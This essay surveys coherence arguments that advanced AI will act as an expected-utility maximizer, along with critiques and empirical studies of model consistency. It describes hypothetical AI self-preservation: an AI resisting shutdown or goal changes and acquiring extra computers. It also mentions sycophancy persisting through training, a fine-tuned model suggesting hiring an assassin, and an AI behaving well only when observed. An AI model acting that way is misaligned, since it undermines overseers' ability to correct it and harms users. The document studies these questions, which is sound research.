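AI safety researchers have often modeled advanced AI as an expected-utility maximizer, even though the model describes people badly. Their main argument is that inconsistent preferences cost an agent things it wants, and that a very capable agent would not put up with the cost. Steve Omohundro published an early version in 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, developed it over the next decade. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises:

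1. If an agent violates any of the expected-utility axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that guarantee it a loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be open to this kind of exploitation.
3. Knowing that an AI acts as if it maximized expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The first two premises imply that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and so act as if it were maximizing expected utility. The AI doesn't have to do the calculation, just as firms don't have to in Friedman's defense of the rational firm. Developers' efforts to build competent systems play the role that competition between firms plays in his argument.

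### Paying $3 for nothing

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. It starts with an apple and $30.

| Trade | What it holds afterward | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Apple for banana | Banana | $29 |
| Banana for carrot | Carrot | $28 |
| Carrot for apple | Apple | $27 |

After ten rounds it has an apple and no money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. No fixed values for the three items could produce these choices. If $u$ is what each item is worth to the agent in dollars, the trades require

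$$u(\text{banana}) - u(\text{apple}) \ge 1, \quad u(\text{carrot}) - u(\text{banana}) \ge 1, \quad u(\text{apple}) - u(\text{carrot}) \ge 1$$

and adding these together gives $0 \ge 3$.

The argument matters for safety because of what Omohundro and others infer about agents that maximize expected utility. Omohundro argued that most goals give an AI reasons to acquire resources and to keep its goal unchanged. These are instrumental goals, things an agent wants because they help it get something else. Suppose an AI cares only about how many chess games it wins, and expects to win 1,000 a year for ten years. If a change to its goal would make it stop playing, it would expect to win fewer games, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

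| Option | Chess games it expects to win |
|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 10,000 |
| Acquire a second computer | 20,000 |
| Let engineers switch it off after a year | 1,000 |
| Let engineers change its goal to checkers after a year | 1,000 |

The AI judges every option by its present goal, so it gives no weight to how much it would enjoy winning at checkers later. It has a reason to get the second computer and to resist the engineers.

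These results depend on a goal with no limit in time or quantity, which Bales calls "broadly-scoped". An AI that wanted only to win one game by Friday would have little use for a second computer, and no reason to object if engineers changed its goal on Saturday. The axioms don't determine which kind of goal an AI will have.

### Any behavior maximizes something

In 2018 Rohin Shah pointed out a problem with the third premise. Whatever an agent does, we can write down a utility function that it maximizes:

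$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent in fact does } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot that only twitches maximizes its own version of this function. It has no use for money or power, and nobody can exploit it.

Bales shows that even the fruit trader can count as a maximizer. It may value a banana above an apple at noon, a carrot above a banana at one o'clock and an apple above a carrot at two, in which case it gained from every trade. So we learn nothing from the claim that an AI maximizes expected utility until we restrict the utility functions it might have. Bales adds that we must restrict its beliefs too. To set either restriction, we need to know something about how people will build the AI.

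Defenders of the argument reply that commercial pressure supplies the restriction. Companies want AI systems that can run long projects, and train them by grading the results. A system that swaps fruit in circles will get a bad grade whether or not it can describe each swap as a gain. This is a good reason to expect advanced AI to care about outcomes. Shah also thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he argues that the axioms do not prove it. The case then depends on forecasts about training and markets, which support consistency mainly on the kinds of task that companies grade.

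### The egg and the wedding album

Writers on AI risk often say that theorems have established the first premise. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, examined the theorems they cite and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the axioms as given and does not concern sure losses. Dutch book arguments describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they apply to agents with inconsistent probabilities and put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, concerns strategies that do worse than an alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

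In reply to Thornley, one critic proved that if an agent has a price for every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences must be transitive. But an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences, so the proof assumes completeness, the axiom that Thornley doubts.

His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose an agent prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the matter. It may still have no preference, in which case it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this, because it would need

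$$U(\text{egg} + \$1) = U(\text{album}) = U(\text{egg})$$

although the agent plainly prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

Such an agent seems vulnerable to a money pump. It starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they cost it a dollar.

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent has already given up the egg and the dollar, so it will not accept the egg alone and keeps the album. The rule never makes it act against a preference, because it has none between the album and the egg. Thornley argues that an agent that follows this rule and knows in advance which trades are coming is immune to every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences, so it avoids sure losses without being an expected-utility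 maximizer.

The gap also affects behavior. Suppose an agent that likes money swaps the egg for the album, then refuses to trade the album back for the egg plus a dollar. If it had been indifferent between the two items, it would have accepted the second trade to gain the dollar.

Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defended money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, objects that the egg and the dollar should not affect what an agent holding the album does next, because it can no longer get them. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is arguing about what is rational, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. An AI with a good memory could follow the rule even if doing so were irrational. That possibility is enough to block the prediction, though it doesn't show that AI systems will have gaps in their preferences.

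Another objection is that the rule gradually closes the gaps. Once the agent has turned down the egg and the dollar, it behaves as if it preferred the album to the egg. Thornley accepts that the agent would act like a utility maximizer after turning down a wide enough range of options, but says this could take a very long time or never happen.

Some defenders asked for an example of a capable system with incomplete preferences. John Wentworth had already suggested groups that trade only when all their members agree. Thornley points out that refusing every swap without a clear gain can be too cautious. Under that policy, an agent that starts with only the egg would refuse to swap it for the album, even if it could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Thornley's own rule permits both swaps but doesn't require them, so an agent following it must also plan ahead to be sure of getting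 the dollar.

### How much consistency is worth

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works, at least for the purpose of modeling AI. He finds the gap in a different axiom, continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10%, one in a billion or smaller still. This may be foolish, but the agent gets a little safety for every penny, so it isn't a guaranteed loss.

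He also doubts that advanced AI would remove every inconsistency that someone could exploit. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol make up a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are circular, yet boards like this survive in highly competitive markets. People who want a company's money have easier methods than a money pump, such as lying to it. Consistency also takes computing power and development effort that might be better used elsewhere, such as in improving an AI's ability to spot fraud.

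The argument still supports a weaker claim, that developers' efforts will push AI toward approximate expected-utility maximization, mostly in situations it often encounters or where someone is likely to exploit it. Katja Grace defends a similar view in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She expects advanced AI to become more consistent until further improvement is no longer worthwhile. The weaker claim is much more plausible than the original conclusion, but it leaves open how close to the ideal an AI will get.

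Defenders also reply that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies until it became a utility maximizer, and would then have no reason to change its utility function. But Bales shows that an inconsistent agent may not want a consistent successor. Suppose the fruit trader builds a successor that likes carrots best, then bananas, then apples. The successor will pay $1 to swap an apple for a carrot. The fruit trader prefers the apple, so it thinks the successor is paying to make things worse. It would accept this only if it expected to lose more to money pumps. An agent that follows Thornley's rule loses nothing to money pumps, so it has even less reason to change.

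### The perfect engine

Someone can accept all these criticisms and still defend the ideal as a limit to reason from. The usual comparison is with thermodynamics. In 1824 Sadi Carnot described a perfect heat engine, and no real engine can turn a larger share of its heat into work:

$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

Defenders of this model argue that any system that is extremely good at bringing about outcomes must resemble an expected-utility maximizer, however messy it is inside. They compare this to the limit on a heat engine's efficiency. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can't be more than 50% efficient. No real engine reaches that limit, but engineers don't need to examine a design's parts to reject it if it promises 60%.

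Carnot's formula lets an engineer measure how far an engine is from the limit of efficiency, but nobody has a comparable formula that connects what an AI can do with how consistent its preferences must be. It isn't clear that the limit for an AI is an expected-utility maximizer, since the agent with the egg and the album wastes nothing and isn't one. Assuming a perfect maximizer isn't necessarily cautious either, since planning for a perfect opponent in the security games was safe only under narrow conditions.

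### Agents inside their world

The standard formula treats the agent as separate from its world, like a person playing a video game. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant used the term "embedded agency" for the realistic case, in which the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. People can also alter the agent, or copy it if it is a program.

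Copying causes trouble for the ideal agent. Suppose a company runs a copy of an AI to find out what it would do, then tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the company asks the AI for $100. If it lands heads, the company pays the AI $10,000, but only if the copy showed that the AI would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 = \$4{,}950$$

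Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. An agent that recalculates its best action after each observation will refuse, so it never gets the $10,000. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays. Self-modification therefore doesn't always lead toward the textbook maximizer. Garrabrant goes further and rejects the independence axiom, because the usual arguments for it assume that agents stop caring about what they might have observed instead.

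An ideal agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including the trillionth digit of pi, but a real agent has limited computing power. It might give each possible digit a 10% chance, and would then lose bets to anyone who had calculated the answer. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard, under which no trader whose strategy is quick to compute can win unlimited money from the agent while risking only a limited amount. They found an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is far too slow to use. Like the money-pump argument, their standard requires that the agent can't be exploited, but only by opponents who also have limited computing power. Russell and Subramanian instead relaxed the ideal by defining a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the best program its machine can run.

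### Breaking the axioms on purpose

Some researchers want AI systems to violate the axioms because the ideal agent is hard to switch off. Stuart Russell explains that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Thornley later proved that, under certain assumptions, an AI will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get someone to press it if it prefers the button pressed. An AI that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

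Thornley's proposed remedy is to give the AI a preferential gap between shutting down sooner and shutting down later. Suppose an AI has no preference between earning $5 before a shutdown today and earning $8 before a shutdown tomorrow. Because this is a preferential gap, the AI still has no preference if the $8 is raised to $9, and it has no reason to spend anything on delaying the shutdown. It still prefers $6 today to $5 today, so it has a reason to do good work.

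Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, would give up continuity as well. If the penalty for evading shutdown is 1,000 points, an AI with a task worth 2,000 points will evade shutdown, and a big enough task can outweigh any finite penalty, so they give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. This works cleanly when the AI is certain what will happen, but the problem with the pennies returns when it is uncertain. An AI that took the priority literally would abandon any amount of useful work to make missing a shutdown instruction slightly less likely.

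They also allow the human's preferences to be incomplete. Someone who has to choose between two answers they can't rank may choose differently next time, which will look irrational to an AI that assumes complete preferences. In their model, an AI has less reason to defer to a person it considers irrational. People who rate AI answers should therefore be able to say when they can't compare two answers.

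### Rational agents with wrong world models

An agent can satisfy every axiom and still behave badly because it misunderstands the world. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study AI systems that choose the best action according to a misspecified model of their environment. They borrow a concept from economics, the Berk–Nash equilibrium, which we can check in three steps:

1. Suppose the agent always takes a certain action, and collect the data that result.
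2. Find the model that fits those data best among the ones the agent can represent.
3. Work out the best action under that model. If it is the original action, the agent is in equilibrium.

Suppose users approve of 80% of answers that agree with them, whether or not the answers are true. An AI that can only interpret approval as a sign of truth will conclude that answers agreeing with users are true 80% of the time. If it expects to do worse by disagreeing, it will keep agreeing and collect more misleading evidence. More data will not help, because the AI cannot represent the correct explanation.

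Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six families of language models. They report that as they varied the rewards, behavior changed from safe to unsafe at sharp boundaries rather than improving steadily. They conclude that developers should work on what an AI can believe and not rely on rewards alone. The theory explains well why flattery could persist through training. But a researcher who can attribute any mistaken model to the AI can make almost any behavior look rational, which is Shah's problem with beliefs in place of utilities. To avoid it, researchers need evidence of the AI's beliefs that doesn't come from the behavior they are trying to explain.

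### Five values and no formula

AI companies do not use a single utility function to specify the behavior they want. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, around five values. It wants models to be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people make their own decisions, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

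Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one and notes that the five values often conflict. The Spec has no formula for trading one value against another, but it does rank instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This ranking is closer to Benavoli and colleagues' absolute priorities than to a weighted sum.

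Under the Spec, models should also support correction and shutdown, whereas Omohundro expected most goals to lead an AI to resist them. The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but should not treat its guess as the user's decision. An expected-utility maximizer would act on the guess once it was confident enough, like the AI in the assistance game that was 97% sure about the tea and served it without asking.

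The Spec is evidence of what OpenAI wants, which may differ from what its training produces. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Companies also train their models to finish long tasks, and defenders of the argument expect this pressure to make the models' goals more consistent.

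## How coherent current AI systems are when measured

Coherence arguments imply that AI systems will become more consistent as they become more capable. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) instead predicted that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He argued that acting only to maximize one utility function is a very strong constraint, and that it gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

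Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 15 experts without telling them his hypothesis. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. Among living things, AI models and organizations alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

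The survey measured the opinions of 11 raters. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub points out that the raters were friends of the survey's author and doubts that the results support the author's conclusions. The survey question also combined how well a single utility function explains an entity's behavior with how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first because it is simple, whereas a large company has many aims and is hard to summarize even if it pursues them efficiently. Organizations raise a further problem because an institution can become famous by being clever or by being well run, and one that is neither is rarely well known enough to be listed. The two qualities can therefore seem opposed among famous institutions even if they are unrelated in general.

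### Variance as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of them. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance, as statisticians do when they compare heuristics with regression. Here the variance comes from one model's repeated attempts. Their measure is

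$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and close to 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

Suppose three models each write a program that has to pass two automatic tests. A pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the target is 1 on both.

| Model | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
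|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always | never | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | half the time | half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A and B fail equally often, but A always fails in the same way. C is much more reliable than either but has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure depends on what kind of errors a model makes, regardless of how many.

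Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025 but are now old. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On all of them, errors became more variable as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 changed its answer to a two-option question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

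Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. As models grew, variance made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions, but its share stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better, because it divides the variance by the number of answers. With model C's numbers, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. Averaging is practical for exam questions but not for agents taking actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

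### Small models that imitate an optimizer

The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves downhill to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each model learned to predict the program's next step from its current position. It then had to take 2,048 steps on its own, each starting where the last one ended. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

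Larger models followed the correct path for longer and finished closer to the bottom. Their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. If this holds for advanced AI, its failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

Such small models are weak evidence for that conclusion. Critics object that the smallest ones missed the bottom because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. Every model learned from paths that led to the right place, so the experiment can't show what happens when developers accidentally reward the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues also worry about this case, and they expect consistent errors to dominate there because more capable models would pursue the wrong goal more accurately.

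### What the ratio leaves out

The most common criticism is that this ratio has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense of consistently pursuing one stable set of goals. A program that gives the same wrong answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, while an AI that almost never fails can count as a "hot mess" if its rare failures are random, even if it is very effective at achieving its goals. Random behavior can also be the best strategy. The airport police in Los Angeles deliberately varied their checkpoints, and an AI that did the same could look erratic to someone comparing its choices from day to day.

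Critics also doubt that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. Models both reason longer and guess more on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues checked for this by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, so differences in difficulty between questions can't be the whole explanation. A longer argument can still make more of the answer options look plausible to any reasoner. A nearly undecided model may also write more before settling on an answer, in which case indecision causes the length. The correlation is solid, but Hägele and colleagues did not study what produces it.

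The researchers accepted part of the criticism. They renamed their measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence", and their revised summary describes its relationship with a model's intelligence as inconsistent. They defended the research by arguing that AI companies work to reduce the total number of errors, which leaves open what the remaining ones will look like. They also argued that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would show up in their data as bias. This is true only if the AI acts on that goal during the test, because one that behaved well whenever researchers were watching would produce no errors to analyze.

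Inconsistency also does little to guarantee safety. People are inconsistent, yet they have taken over most of the planet from other animals.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

A year earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had found much more order by asking models what they preferred. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, which had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, using the formula

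$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average utility of an outcome, $\sigma^2$ is how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ is worth 1 more than $y$ on average and both variances are 0.5, the model picks $x$ about 84% of the time. Like quantal response, the formula allows inconsistent answers but makes them rarer as the difference in utility grows.

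The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences, like those of the fruit trader, also became rarer with size. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so random answers would be circular a quarter of the time. The largest models' answers were circular less than 1% of the time. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

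These results are good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently when they have to choose, but weaker evidence that the models pursue anything. Any fixed ranking avoids circular preferences, even one based on how cheerful each description sounds. The method also hides one kind of inconsistency, because Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always said "A" would appear indifferent between the options. Larger models gave more decisive answers, so this probably affects them less. The museum question comes closer to testing action, but the model still only names a painting.

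On choices over time, larger models moved away from the ideal agent. Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 now or another sum later, and the answers of larger models better fit a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Such a curve produces the same reversals that economists explain in people with the parameter beta, such as planning to wait for a larger sum and then taking the smaller one once it is immediate. (The main analysis left out models whose answers were too erratic to produce a curve.)

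Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals in this way, though Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

### The option of having no preference

The most widely noticed finding in *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, was that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favored some countries over others, as it had in the earlier study. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

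This is the dispute over the completeness axiom in a new setting. A researcher who accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer will always find a preference. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how the researcher asks.

GPT-4o may still favor some countries despite its neutral answers. It may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply to a question about the value of lives, as a prejudiced person might. If it had no leaning, its forced choices should have split about evenly, but they favored the same countries. So it probably has some systematic tendency, which disappears when it can decline to choose. That is reassuring for a chatbot, but less so for an AI that has to choose, such as one dividing scarce medicine between two hospitals.

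Khan and colleagues found other signs of instability. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models rated pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, and some ratings changed considerably when the models were asked to give reasons first.

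Newer models answer more consistently, at least when a question is reworded. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that eight of nine models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, while people did so only about 85% of the time. The effect of changing the order of the options varied more. Reversing them on a question about interest in politics moved people's answers by 4.4 percentage points, three models' answers by half a point or less, and a Mistral model's by more than 10 points. A model can also give stable answers without holding consistent views. Another model, Scout, was more likely than people to repeat its answer to an identical question, but also more likely to agree with two opposite descriptions of its personality.

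### Characters learned from text

A language model may have no single set of preferences to measure. Developers first train it to predict the next word in text, and to do that well it has to imitate many different people and fictional characters. Further training makes it write mostly as one character, a helpful assistant. On this view, any goals belong to the character, and a different prompt can bring out a character with different goals.

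In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot can say it has thought of an object without having picked one, which a person would rarely do. If the user regenerates the chatbot's final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

*Utility Engineering* contains some evidence for this view. To compare political opinions, Mazeika and colleagues had one model, Llama 3.3, answer as more than 30 politicians and party representatives. Its answers spread out clearly from left to right, while different models answering as themselves gave similar answers. One model thus produced different utility functions depending on whom it was playing.

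*An Economy of AI Agents*, by the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025), describes a model that researchers trained to write computer code with security holes. The model then also suggested that a user who was having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. This makes more sense if the training moved the model toward a character who wants to do harm than if it taught only a bad coding habit. Hadfield and Koh also mention that language models learn from economics textbooks. A model that behaves like *homo economicus* may therefore be imitating the agent those textbooks describe.

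There is also evidence against the idea that a model can accurately play anyone it has read about. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer survey questions as people from 15 countries would. The models' answers differed from real people's answers about six times as much as answers from different countries differed from each other. When a program optimized the prompts for this task, the models' answers still differed about twice as much. These results don't rule out that the models were playing roles inaccurately.

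Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models from different companies had more similar utilities, and that they could read much of a model's ranking from its internal activity. These findings suggest that the preferences don't come only from the prompt. But role-play could also explain both findings, because companies train their models to play similar assistants, and a model playing a character has to represent that character's preferences.

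The character view has the same weakness as the claim that every agent maximizes some utility function. If a model does something unexpected, someone can always say that it switched characters. To be useful, the view has to predict which character a given prompt or kind of training will bring out. It does give a good reason to be cautious about measured utilities, because a utility function fitted to the usual assistant may stop applying when the prompt or the training changes. Lucas made a similar point about spending rules fitted under an old policy, which may not hold under a new one.

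### Tests of the newest models

Several tests from 2026 measure whether models are reliably correct, which is narrower than coherence. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics problems five times each. Adding irrelevant information to the problems lowered accuracy from 55% to 44%, but the answers were as stable as before, scoring about 0.87 on a scale where 1 means the same answer all five times. The irrelevant information must therefore have led the models to wrong answers that they then repeated. This bias is evidence against expecting the errors of AI systems to be mostly random.

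*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google published in November 2026, points the other way. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four, an original and three close variants. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

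Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get four tries in a row right only

$$0.97^4 \approx 89\%$$

of the time. But the result also shows what kind of errors these are. Given four tries, the five best models got at least one right answer in every family, so there was no family of questions that they always failed. They had the ability and did not use it every time.

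Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to expose such failures. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the scores understate how reliable the newest models are on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. Whether an AI can count the mugs in a picture also doesn't show whether it has stable goals, or any goals at all.
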